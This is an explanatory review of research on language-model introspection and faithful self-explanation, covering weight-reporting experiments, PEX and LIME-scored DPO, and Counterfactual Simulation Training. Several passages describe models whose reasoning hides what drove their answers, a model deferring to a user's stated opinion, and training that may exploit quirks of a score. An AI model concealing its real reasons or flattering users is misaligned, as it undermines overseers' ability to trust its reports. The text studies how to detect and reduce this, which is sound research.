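The buyer picks condo A by a small margin. Suppose a model that follows these weights reports the first two correctly but gives −40 for ceiling height. Under the reported weights, condo A scores 32 + 30 − 10 = 52 and condo B scores 8 + 80 − 30 = 58, so they favor condo B even though the model picks condo A.

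The error is small, and on most pairs of condos it would make no difference. It matters here because the two condos are nearly tied.

### Estimating the weights from the choices

A fine-tuned model won't learn exactly the weights that generated its examples. If it learned −40 for ceiling height where the data implied −60, then −40 is the accurate report. Plunkett and colleagues therefore estimated the weights each model was actually using, by giving it new choices and fitting a logistic regression to its answers:

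P(model picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = Σ wᵢ × dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is option A's value on attribute i minus option B's, divided by the attribute's range. For the two condos, d is 0.6 for area, −0.5 for light and −0.5 for ceiling height. Picking condo A shows only that 0.6 times the weight on area probably exceeds half the sum of the other two weights, and many sets of weights satisfy that. Each further choice rules out some of them. The regression finds the weights that best fit all the choices, with a mild penalty that shrinks the weights towards zero.

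The estimated weights correlated with the instilled ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues think the remaining gap plausibly reflects common-sense biases the models already had, such as the assumption that most people would like a larger condo.

### Asking for the weights

To get the reports, the researchers opened a fresh conversation, named the character, showed two options, and asked how heavily the model believed it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. The model had to fill in five numbers without mentioning its decision. It had not made that decision in this conversation, so a correct reply has to come from something that fine-tuning left in its parameters.

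For the second round of fine-tuning, the researchers wrote correct reports for half of the contexts and tested the models on the other half. The table gives the correlations between the weights each model reported and the weights estimated from its choices.

| Compared with the estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
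| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after training on accurate reports, in contexts left out of that training | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the schematic objective, the first round minimises an answer loss and the second minimises a rule loss. Neither loss compares the model's reports with its own choices. The example reports contained the instilled weights, which the models followed imperfectly. A model that reported the instilled weights exactly would have scored 0.84 or 0.87, so the scores of 0.74 and 0.75 are closer to the practical ceiling than they look.

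People report the weights behind their own choices about as accurately as models do. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people for these weights and compared them with the weights estimated from their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86, depending on the study.

The correlation between two sets of weights doesn't directly measure how often they imply the same choice. For a correlation of r, the probability that they do is 1 − arccos(r)/180°, assuming that the weights average about zero, that differences between options point in every direction equally often, and that the model always picks the option its weights favour. For GPT-4o, this gives about 68% before report training and 77% after it, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are idealised rather than measured, but they suggest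 that the reports would still mispredict a fair number of choices.

Reported weights can also correlate perfectly with the true weights and still predict the wrong choice. In the condo example, reported weights of 40, 70 and −10 correlate perfectly with the true 40, 100 and −60, because each is half the true weight plus 20. With the reported weights, condo A scores 50.5 and condo B scores 56.5, which wrongly predicts a choice of B. Adding the same amount to every weight can change which option scores higher, while halving every weight cannot. Counting how many choices the reported weights predict would catch such errors, and the data needed are already available.

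### Weights that nobody instilled

Most of what people want to know about a model did not come from an experimenter's fine-tuning. Plunkett and colleagues therefore created 100 new characters, each with a new kind of decision, and left them out of all training. The model had to rely on its existing beliefs about, for example, which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The researchers had the model make 100 decisions for each character, estimated its weights as before, and asked it to report them.

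Training on accurate reports in the original contexts raised the correlation in the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models learned more than how to recite numbers from fine-tuning.

The result for the models' own weights is the most interesting in the experiment, but it lacks an important control. The instilled weights were random, so a model couldn't guess them from common sense about what people like. The models' own weights for a breakfast cereal presumably come from common sense, so a model could report them fairly well by estimating what a typical buyer wants. In a later replication, open models with no fine-tuning on preferences already gave reports that matched their choices better than chance, and the researchers suspected that common sense explained both the reports and the choices. Report training might have made GPT-4o better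 at examining its own choices, or better at turning ordinary expectations about buyers into numbers between −100 and 100.

### What the controls leave open

The controls are good in the contexts with instilled weights. Because the weights are random, the model can't guess them from common preferences, and the near-zero correlations in the table's first row confirm this. Asking for the weights in a fresh conversation prevents the model from inferring them from its earlier answers. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), who are sceptical of most claims that language models can introspect, call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field in *Can LLMs Introspect?*.

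Plunkett and colleagues describe two ways a model could learn to report its weights correctly. It might detect the main elements of its choice process as the process runs, which would count as "introspection". Or fine-tuning might store information such as "Macbeth cares a lot about natural light", which the model retrieves when asked. They call this "cached self-knowledge". The stored information would be true, but the report would not depend on the model actually using those weights, because fine-tuning would have caused both the choices and the report.

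Two of the same researchers described a general form of the problem in a forum post, *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025). In such tests, an experimenter changes something inside a model and checks whether the model's report changes to match. Morris and Plunkett call it "causal bypassing" when the change produces an accurate report without acting through the state being reported. They compare this to a person who correctly says they are relying on the availability heuristic (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind), but only because they have read that people generally do. The difference matters because stored self-knowledge may be missing or wrong in situations that training never covered.

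The decisions with native weights help somewhat, because nobody fine-tuned the models on Jean Valjean's choice of cereals, so that fine-tuning is unlikely to have stored his weights. But a model could still guess them using common sense. It couldn't guess random weights that way, though it could have cached them during fine-tuning. A convincing test would need random weights that influenced the model's choices without also teaching it a fact about them, and it is hard to see how to do that by training on examples.

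Singh and colleagues add that the weights are not private. Anyone who can sample enough of the model's choices can estimate them, which is how the researchers knew the right answers in the first place. The model's advantage is only over an observer who sees a single conversation. (Comparing it with another model trained on the same data is a stricter test.)

### What a linear fit says about computation

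The original experiment's title refers to "complex internal processes", but the experiment measured the model's choices and reports. The weights come from a regression that would return five numbers for any pattern of choices.

A model might always pick the brighter condo and ignore everything else. A regression on its choices would give light a large weight and the other attributes weights near zero. A report of "light 100, everything else 0" would then score almost perfectly, even though the model never computed a weighted sum. Another model might count high ceilings against a condo only when the condo is large. No single weight describes this, so the regression would give ceiling height some average weight, and a model that reported the same average would score well without mentioning the condition.

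How well the fitted weights predict new choices gives some indication of whether a linear rule fairly summarizes the model's behavior. Training with five random weights and 100 contexts would also naturally teach the model to use a weighted sum. But a network could make the same choices by computing a weighted sum, by comparing attributes one at a time, or by some mixture of methods, and the choices alone won't always show which it used.

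In experiments with people, Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked participants how much each attribute had counted and, separately, which overall method they had used, including which shortcuts. Only between a third and a half named the fully correct method, two to three times what chance would give. People can evidently know roughly how much each attribute counted without knowing how they combined them. Plunkett and colleagues asked their models only for the weights.

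### Replication in open models

GPT-4o's parameters are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI could look for the weights inside it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the first stage on open models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They added small sets of extra parameters, called adapters, to frozen models and trained them on choices for 100 characters. They gave the models no examples of reports.

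Every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters learned to choose according to its instilled weights, which had a correlation of about 0.9 with the estimated weights. In the comparison across sizes, only the 32-billion-parameter model began to report its weights accurately. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended with negative correlations between the weights they reported and the weights behind their choices. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

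With better training settings, the largest model improved in an odd order:

| Training checkpoint | Choices match instilled weights | Reports match choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The reports became accurate long after the choices did. Google's Gemma 4 showed no such delay, but model size still affected the results. Among 15 training runs, the only ones that produced both good choices and accurate reports used the 31-billion-parameter version. In every other run with good choices, the reports matched them at 0.3 or below. The original result therefore holds in other models, but not in small ones, and it depends on how the training goes.

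The two checkpoints are useful to compare because both choose well but only one reports accurately. Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from one layer after another to see when the instilled preferences disappeared. They disappeared five or six layers earlier in the model with accurate reports. One possible reason is that the parts of the model that put things into words can use the preferences only if they are stored early enough.

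The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 could not report the weights behind its choices after training on all 40 layers. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate. Training only later layers gave correlations between reported and actual weights of around zero or below, so the improvement did not come just from training fewer parameters. This method differs from the others in that it adds no loss on the reports and changes only which layers are trained.

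### Shared parts

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for evidence of "grounding", meaning that a report has the same cause as the choice it describes. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on a single new character. One adapter in each pair sat on top of the early checkpoint and reported inaccurately, while the other sat on top of the late checkpoint and reported accurately. For each adapter, they estimated how much every part contributed to the choices and to the reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were. Similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones.

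They checked this by switching on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and testing it on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full adapter's effect.

This is better evidence about internal processes than any correlation between reports and choices, because it concerns the parts of the model that produce both. It also changes what caching would mean, because if a single stored preference drives both the choice and the report, the report describes something the model uses, even if the model never observes itself choosing. Singh and colleagues would still not call this "introspection", which in their strong sense requires the model to represent its own state as a state. A shared cause may be enough for someone who only wants to know why the model picked condo A.

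The accurate and inaccurate reporters started from different checkpoints, however, so some other effect of longer training could explain the difference in similarity. A comparison of 100 characters within the early checkpoint avoids this problem, but it found only a weak correlation between similarity and accurate reporting, about 0.2 and barely distinguishable from zero. The scores of the two groups of adapters also overlap. Atkinson and colleagues accept that their method separates groups but can't certify an individual model, and that a low score is weak evidence either way.

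### Rules of other forms

In all of these experiments, the prompt supplies most of the rule by naming the five attributes, implying that each has a weight, and fixing the scale. The model only has to fill in five numbers. GPT-3 also had to work out the form of its rule, which it usually got wrong. It might have done better on a task that asked "how much does the word 'lizard' count?" GPT-4o is also a much stronger model, so the difference in results has at least two possible causes.

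Plunkett and colleagues tested only decisions that involve weighing attributes, and they expect that the benefit of their report training does not yet generalise very far. The obvious next step would be to test a rule with an exception, such as a buyer who minds high ceilings only in large condos, and to let the model describe the rule in its own words. Researchers could still score the description by how well it predicts the model's choices, but they would need a simulator again because they could no longer directly compare five reported weights with the five actual ones.

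## Preferring explanations that score high on consistency

An explanation in ordinary prose doesn't come with five numbers to check against the model's choices. It may still be possible to say which of two explanations fits an answer better, and a ranking is all that DPO needs. The recipe goes like this:

1. The model answers a question, and the researchers hold that answer fixed.
2. The model writes several explanations of the answer, with enough randomness that they differ.
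3. A formula scores how consistent each explanation is with the answer.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the high scorers to the low scorers.

This method uses the consistency loss from the schematic objective, without the answer loss or rule loss. Nobody has to supply a correct explanation, but the result depends heavily on the formula in step 3.

### Weight of evidence

Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation can't support an answer and its opposite equally well. They asked GPT-4 to explain why a hotel review was genuine and then why it was fake, and the model pointed to the review's positive language both times.

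Their score is called PEX, for "prediction-explanation consistency". It borrows the concept of weight of evidence from statistics, which measures how far a piece of evidence shifts the odds of a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is the model's answer a, and the evidence is the explanation e. For a question q,

PEX = log [P(a | q, e) / P(not a | q, e)] − log [P(a | q) / P(not a | q)].

The first term is the log-odds the model gives its answer after reading the explanation, and the second is the log-odds without it. In theory, PEX also equals the log of the ratio between the model's probability of writing e when justifying a and its probability of writing e when justifying the opposite answer. Zhao and Daumé avoid computing it that way because the probability of a long text is hard to estimate and depends on its length.

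Suppose a model gives a review an 80% chance of being truthful. (These numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.)

| Explanation | P(truthful) | Odds | PEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 4 to 1 | |
| "It describes the broken shower in detail" | 0.96 | 24 to 1 | log(24/4) = 1.79 |
| "It uses a lot of positive language" | 0.60 | 1.5 to 1 | log(1.5/4) = −0.98 |

The second explanation scores below 0 even though the model, after reading it, would still call the review truthful. Zhao and Daumé count scores below 0 as inconsistent and, following earlier work, scores above 2 as consistent.

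PEX scores an explanation against one answer at a time. "All birds can fly" would score well as an explanation of why sparrows can fly, because it makes "yes" more likely, and the model's answer about penguins would not affect the score.

### Fake reviews

Zhao and Daumé tested three open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B and Yi 1.5 9B, on telling genuine reviews from fake ones. They first fine-tuned the models on the labels, because without this the models did little better than guessing. After fine-tuning, 61.7% to 85.6% of the explanations scored below zero, depending on the model, hence the paper's headline figure of more than 62%.

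Some of these scores are suspiciously low. Mistral's average on hotel reviews was −5.6, so a typical explanation divided the odds of the model's own answer by about 270. A text written to defend an answer is unlikely to contain such strong evidence against it. The fine-tuning taught the models to judge a review on its own, so any text placed between the review and the verdict might make them less certain. Scoring irrelevant text in place of the explanation would show how much of the effect comes from this. DPO depends more on how the explanations rank than on where zero falls, and the rankings agreed moderately well across three wordings of the prompt.

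For training, Zhao and Daumé sampled 80 explanations per review and paired some from the top 10% with some from the bottom 10% (5% for product reviews). They tested faithfulness separately, and the last column shows the results.

| Model and reviews | Average PEX: before → after DPO | Student's F1: labels only / explanations before DPO / after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, hotels | −5.6 → −0.5 | 55.5 / 66.2 / 69.8 |
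| Llama 2, hotels | −3.9 → 2.7 | 59.6 / 58.3 / 63.4 |
| Yi 1.5, hotels | 1.3 → 5.1 | 63.0 / 66.0 / 70.9 |
| Mistral, products | −6.5 → −3.7 | 83.2 / 85.2 / 86.7 |
| Llama 2, products | −4.4 → −1.8 | 88.6 / 89.2 / 91.6 |
| Yi 1.5, products | −1.7 → 0.1 | 67.8 / 75.5 / 85.2 |

PEX rose in all six cases. Zhao and Daumé report gains of 43.1% to 292.3%, but percentages are not very informative for a score that can be negative. The 43.1% is Mistral's rise from −6.5 to −3.7, so the average explanation still counts against the answer. The 292.3% is Yi's rise from 1.3 to 5.1, which is a large percentage because 1.3 is close to zero. Llama 2's rise on hotel reviews was larger in absolute terms.

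### Can a student learn from the explanations?

Zhao and Daumé recognised that explanations could become more consistent without becoming more faithful. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an outsider predict the model's verdicts, so they trained a "student" model to imitate the classifier. The student saw 10 or 20 reviews with the classifier's verdicts and explanations, then predicted the classifier's verdicts on new reviews without explanations. The F1 score in the table measures accuracy, accounting for both missed cases and false alarms.

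Students trained on the DPO explanations did better in every case, by 1.5 to 9.7 points. The largest gain is also the noisiest, because it comes mostly from runs with only 10 reviews, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

This is a real test because the student never receives the PEX score. But PEX and the student's score are not closely correlated. Mistral's original explanations of hotel reviews had a very poor average PEX but still raised the student's score by 10.7 points over labels alone. Yi's explanations of product reviews had the smallest rise in PEX and the largest rise in the student's score.

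The classifiers were also right more than 90% of the time, so a student that learned to spot fake reviews would predict their verdicts well. An explanation that gives good general advice about fake reviews would help the student even if the classifier had used some other clue. One control would be to train students on another model's explanations of the same verdicts. If those helped just as much, the gain would be little evidence of how this classifier works.

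### Restating the answer

The easiest way to raise PEX is to repeat the answer in the explanation. A model given the text "this review is truthful" will probably classify the review as truthful. Zhao and Daumé print four explanations, and the two from after DPO open by restating the verdict, while the two from before it do not. Two examples are too few to show how common this is, but deleting such sentences and scoring the rest would show it.

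One of these examples also shows an improvement. Before DPO, the model argued that a review was truthful because it recommended another hotel, and called this "a practical and often truthful element". That phrase comes almost word for word from a sample explanation in the prompt. After DPO, the model cited details from the review itself, such as the view and the missing coffee. So the training may have both encouraged restatement and discouraged copying.

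The student test is less vulnerable to restatement, because the student already gets the verdict as a label.

### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

A model's explanation can support its answer while drawing on different parts of the question than the answer did. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026) try to measure this with feature attribution, which estimates how much each word of an input contributed to an output.

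Admoni and colleagues mainly use an attribution method called LIME. It makes 500 copies of the question with different words blanked out and records how likely the model is to produce the same output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts this likelihood from which words are present, and each word's weight is its attribution. They run LIME once for the answer and once for each of five explanations. An explanation scores well if the words that made the answer likely also made the explanation likely.

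CC-SHAP, an earlier measure by Parcalabescu and Frank, works on the same principle but takes more than four minutes per example. Admoni and colleagues used faster attribution methods to build a benchmark of over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models and four sets of multiple-choice questions.

In one example, the answer "windy" depended mainly on the words "sails" and "windy". The best of the five explanations said that wind fills sails, and the worst was about calm seas.

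They first compared the attributions using cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It hardly distinguished the explanations. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the worst of five explanations averaged 0.077 and the best 0.087. Admoni and colleagues blame its sensitivity to the size of the attributions. If four words have attributions of 10, 3, 2 and 1 for the answer and 10, 1, 2 and 3 for the explanation, the cosine similarity is 0.96 because the first word dominates, even though the other three are in reverse order.

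Their replacement was Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings:

score = 1 − 6 × Σ dᵢ² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between word i's two ranks. In the four-word example it is 0.2. On ECQA the worst explanations now averaged 0.051 and the best 0.318.

A wider spread of scores makes it easier to build preference pairs, but it isn't evidence of a better measure, because five random numbers also have a clear highest and lowest. Spearman correlation gives the order of two unimportant words as much weight as the order of two important ones, and with LIME the order of unimportant words may be mostly noise.

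### Results across domains

Admoni and colleagues used DPO to train each model to prefer its best explanation to its worst. The table shows average Spearman scores on new questions. In the middle column, the trained model only explains the original model's answers. In the last column, it gives both the answers and the explanations.

| Model, training questions → test questions | Before training | Trained model explains | Trained model answers and explains |
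|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ECQA → ECQA | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| 8B, ARC-Easy → ARC-Easy | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| 3B, ECQA → ECQA | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
| 3B, ARC-Easy → ARC-Easy | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.232 |
| 8B, ECQA → CODAH | 0.195 | 0.183 | 0.216 |
| 8B, ARC-Easy → ARC-Challenge | 0.118 | 0.139 | 0.133 |

When the trained model did both jobs, scores also rose on all the unfamiliar datasets, by about 10% to 14%. These gains are only 0.015 to 0.026 points on a scale from −1 to 1. For comparison, sampling five explanations from the untrained 8B model on ECQA and keeping the best would give a score of about 0.31.

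The smaller model's gain on ECQA nearly disappears when the original model gives the answers. Training must therefore have changed which words influence the answers, as well as which influence the explanations. Accuracy changed by no more than about 1.5% on the datasets used for training, but fell by 3.6 points when the 8B model trained on ECQA was tested on CODAH.

In a smaller trial with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the score of the worst explanations rose only from 0.108 to 0.109, and the median fell slightly. Admoni and colleagues interpret this as a weaker version of the same pattern, but it looks more like no effect.

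### Improvements that stay with one attribution method

Admoni and colleagues repeated the training with a second attribution method, based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Training with either method raised the scores computed with that method, but the gains mostly did not appear in scores computed with the other.

Admoni and colleagues conclude that consistency has several dimensions and that each method captures a different one. They also compared how the two methods ranked the same explanations on 10,880 ECQA questions. The methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would average the same figures, so on these figures the methods agree no better than chance about which explanations are best, although the researchers call this "moderate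 agreement".

The scores can't be pure noise, because training on noise wouldn't have raised them on new questions. The model learned something that raises its LIME scores. It may have learned to write explanations that rely on the same evidence as its answers, or something shallower, such as how closely to follow the question's wording.

Admoni and colleagues argue that the model isn't exploiting quirks of the score, since cosine similarity also improved by up to 92.8%, though that gain was from about 0.011 to 0.021. More importantly, both scores compare the same LIME attributions, so a quirk of LIME could raise both. The failure to transfer to another attribution method is better evidence, and it suggests that the model is exploiting such quirks.

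### Why SFT failed in one study and worked in another

Admoni and colleagues also tried SFT on the explanations that DPO trained the model to prefer. This lowered the average score on ECQA from 0.182 to 0.107, whereas DPO raised it to 0.206. They conclude that a model needs to be trained on bad explanations alongside good ones.

A study from December 2025 got good results from SFT alone. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka trained two sizes of Tulu 2 on explanations that contain one important word. To find that word, they blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured

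influence of word w = P(answer | text) − P(answer | text without w).

In "I hate waking up early", the most influential word is "hate". Explanations based on this word came in three styles. The model could name the word, copy the text with the word blanked out, or replace the word so that the answer should change, as in "I love waking up early". An explanation passed if making the edit changed the model's answer.

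The larger model's pass rate on tweet sentiment rose from 14% to 26% for naming the word, from 11% to 20% for blanking it out, and from 30% to 60% for replacing it. Across both models, three tasks and three styles, 15 of 18 pass rates rose. Training on correct labels alone did not have this effect. Models that had learned to name the word also did better in the other two styles.

This transfer across styles is less certain than it sounds, because Doi and colleagues discarded explanations that broke the format, which left different sets of texts before and after training. Of 5,000 attempts by the larger model to blank out a word, 1,291 were usable before training, but only 175 after it had learned to name words.

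The larger model's answers also changed after it learned to name words, and its accuracy on news topics fell from 82% to 60%. A less certain model may change its answer more readily when any word is removed, which would raise the pass rate without better explanations. However, accuracy on tweets rose.

The two studies used very different explanations for SFT. Doi and colleagues calculated the influential word and made it the whole explanation, so every training example taught the model to report it. Admoni and colleagues picked the best of five paragraphs the model had already written, and SFT made everything in that paragraph more likely, not only what made it score well. In DPO, much of what two explanations of the same answer have in common cancels out, so training concentrates on the differences. This would explain DPO's advantage, but not why SFT did worse than no training.

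They also measured different properties. Doi and colleagues tested the content of an explanation by acting on it, while Admoni and colleagues tested which words of the question made the model likely to write the explanation, whether or not the explanation mentions those words. A model could learn to name the right word without changing anything LIME would detect.

SFT can also work on longer explanations. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) used several faithfulness metrics to train models' step-by-step reasoning. DPO improved the metric it was trained on in 29 of 30 settings, and SFT did so in 26. Admoni and colleagues' comparison covers only one model, one dataset and one attribution method, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

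### What an independent test would need

All three projects trained on a score and then reported a rise in the same score or a closely related one. Doi and colleagues, for example, chose words whose removal lowers the probability of the answer, then checked whether removing the chosen word changes the answer. A rise on new inputs shows that the model learned something general, but the test can't detect problems that the training score misses.

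A second metric is useful only if an explanation can pass the first and fail the second. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* finds that faithfulness metrics can disagree substantially, even about which explanations to select. Training for Doi and colleagues' models rewarded words that are necessary for the answer, but those words may not be enough to produce it. One check that takes little compute would be sufficiency, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* measures by keeping only the most important parts of the input and seeing whether the answer stays the same.

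General skill can also raise a score. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and found that success rose steeply with model size, with a correlation of 0.87. Larger models may be better at describing their own behavior, but a model that is good at turning a negative review into a positive one will pass this test whether or not it can describe how it classifies reviews. After training, Doi and colleagues' larger model succeeded at replacing words 60% of the time, compared with 44% for the examples it had learned from, which also suggests some general editing skill.

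The strongest test would use a model whose reasons for answering are already known to the researchers. Zaman and Srivastava built such models to evaluate metrics, and their results give reason to be cautious about attribution scores. For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP scored the faithful one higher 35% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and task.

The same approach could test a training method. Researchers could train one review classifier on data in which every review that mentions breakfast is fake, and a second on data without this pattern. They would then apply DPO with PEX to both, using only reviews that never mention breakfast. If the training improves faithfulness, the first model should cite breakfast more often than before when it explains its verdicts on new reviews that mention breakfast, and the second should not. A model could not pass this test by restating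 its verdict or giving good general advice about fake reviews.

The researchers would also have to confirm that the first classifier uses the word, for example by adding "breakfast" to genuine reviews and checking whether its classifications change. Zaman and Srivastava's edits worked well for simple facts, but for analogies, the edited models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation less than half the time.

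## Rewarding explanations that predict how answers change

The DPO methods score an explanation against one answer at a time, so they never check what it implies about other inputs. Chen and colleagues checked this with a simulator but did not train on its score. Two projects from 2026 come closer to training on this kind of check. Both give a model an input and a counterfactual input, usually a copy with one controlled change, and reward explanations that fit how the change affects the answer.

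### Counterfactual Simulation Training in five steps

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Most of their experiments use cues, which are phrases in the prompt that may sway the answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the cue moves the model from A to B, a reader should be able to work out from the reasoning that the model would otherwise have picked A. If the cue makes no difference, the model should not claim in its reasoning that it did. Counterfactual simulation training (CST) only rewards reasoning that reveals the model's deference to the professor, and doesn't try to stop the model from deferring.

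The cue experiments go through five steps:

1. A program inserts a cue into each question. The question without the cue serves as the counterfactual.
2. The model reasons about both versions separately and answers them.
3. A simulator reads the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer, then predicts the model's answer to the version without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning, making up to ten attempts to find a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
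5. The model trains to produce the reasoning that passed and to avoid the reasoning that failed.

Steps two to five repeat for up to six rounds, so the scores keep up with changes in the model. The score itself is

score = 1 if the simulator's prediction matches the model's answer to the counterfactual, and 0 otherwise.

Hase and Potts also run the simulator with the model's answer but without its reasoning. The reasoning is "actively helpful" if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and "actively harmful" if it does the reverse.

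When the cue changed the model's answer, the rewriting instructions are to argue strongly for the answer the model gives without the cue, state that the cue is the reason for changing it, and end with the answer the model actually gave. When the cue did not change the answer, the instructions are to say so.

For a question x, the loss is

loss = −R × log P(good reasoning, answer | x) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − P(bad reasoning, answer | x)).

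The first term is the usual SFT loss. The second is an "unlikelihood" loss, which rises as the bad reasoning becomes more likely. The full formula adds a tiny constant inside the second logarithm to keep it finite. The weight R is 5 for reasoning that helped or harmed the simulator, so these examples count for more.

The training presumably applies the second term one token at a time, because a whole passage of reasoning has such a low probability that the term would be close to zero. With natural logarithms, an unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 would then add 0.92 to the loss, before the weight R is applied, and one with a probability of 0.1 would add only 0.04. Hase and Potts saw little difference between mixing weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 1, which suggests that the exact balance between the terms isn't critical.

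In the schematic objective, this is a consistency loss with no answer loss. It doesn't use the correct answers, because the simulator has to predict the model's answer, right or wrong.

### The last doughnut

In one test question, a woman who had eaten a doughnut her husband was saving for the morning asked whether this was morally unacceptable, adding that she thought the answer was no. OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b said no, but it said yes when the question omitted her opinion. Before CST, its reasoning mentioned her opinion but didn't present it as a reason for the answer, which it justified by calling the act minor. After CST, the model again said no, but it first reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would answer yes, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match her view.

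The new reasoning predicts the model's behaviour much better, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer before this training. The woman's opinion might originally have made the lenient view seem more reasonable, with no separate step in which the model judged the act wrong and then overruled itself. Training on the rewritten script could have created that step. The simulator's score can't show whether the model learned to describe its old process or learned a new one that is easier to describe. The difference may not matter to someone monitoring the trained model, provided the answer really does follow from the written reasoning, but it matters to anyone who wants to use CST to find out how the original model worked.

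### Recall, specificity and G-mean

Accuracy is a poor measure for the cue experiments because cues usually don't change the answer. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, the cues that Hase and Potts reserved for testing changed gpt-oss-120b's answer 16% of the time. A simulator that always predicted "no change" would be right 84% of the time but would never detect a cue's influence.

They therefore use the geometric mean of two rates:

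G-mean = √(recall × specificity).

Recall is the share of changed answers that the simulator predicts will change, and specificity is the share of unchanged answers that it predicts will stay the same. With a recall of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.98, the G-mean is √(0.50 × 0.98) = 0.70. The simulator that always predicts "no change" has a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its G-mean is 0, whereas a plain average would be 0.5.

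On MMLU, CST raised the G-mean for gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points on a 100-point scale. The paper's abstract calls these points of accuracy. On four other datasets, covering sentence entailment, law and two kinds of moral question, the gains ranged from 31 to 48 points. The simulator did about as well as before when it saw only the answers, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

On the entailment questions, Hase and Potts report that recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. Those rates imply that G-mean rose by more than 55 points, which is larger than any gain in the paper, so the two sets of figures may come from different runs, though both show a large improvement.

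Asking for faithful reasoning in the prompt helped much less than CST. Describing the simulation test to Alibaba's Qwen3 235B raised its G-mean by 11 points, while CST raised it by 36. Giving gpt-oss-120b more reasoning effort made almost no difference.

The table shows how the gains carried over to other questions, and what happened when the cue argued against an option.

| Model and training | Test questions | G-mean before | G-mean after |
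|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, cues on MMLU | MMLU | 51 | 79 |
| gpt-oss-20b, cues on MMLU | ARC (school science) | 55 | 90 |
| gpt-oss-20b, cues on MMLU | ETHICS (everyday moral questions) | 36 | 64 |
| gpt-oss-20b, cues on MMLU | MedQA (medical exams) | 25 | 72 |
| Qwen3 235B, persuading cues on MMLU | MMLU | 34 | 72 |
| Qwen3 235B, dissuading cues on MMLU | MMLU | 53 | 57 |

A dissuading cue might be a comment marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts describe the last row as a failure to generalise, which is surprising because they trained on the same four dissuading cues that they tested. The model fitted its training examples perfectly but did not do the same on new questions. Hase and Potts suspect that language models handle negation badly. Every question had two options, so "A is wrong" carries the same information as "B is right", and the trouble must lie in how the model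 handles the wording.

### Why ordinary questions gain so little

In a second set of experiments, a language model wrote the counterfactuals, for instance by changing "most" to "least" or by asking about a different mixture of substances. Hase and Potts kept only those on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator couldn't succeed by answering the question itself. Rewriting worked less often here, so they also sampled 16 lines of reasoning per question in case one passed without rewriting.

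On these generic counterfactuals, CST improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points, and only part of that gain came from the reasoning. The advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on the entailment questions and from 1.5 to 3 points on one set of moral questions. On the other moral questions and on law, accuracy rose because the model's answers became easier to predict even without the reasoning. There was no gain on MMLU.

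In one example of what success would look like, the model was asked whether a man with a backpack, looking at white objects on the ground, must be hiking. It answered no, and before training its reason was that he might be on a street. When the counterfactual put him on a mountain trail, the simulator predicted yes, but the model still answered no. After training, the model's reason was that he might just be standing there, which also applies on the trail and so is closer to a general rule.

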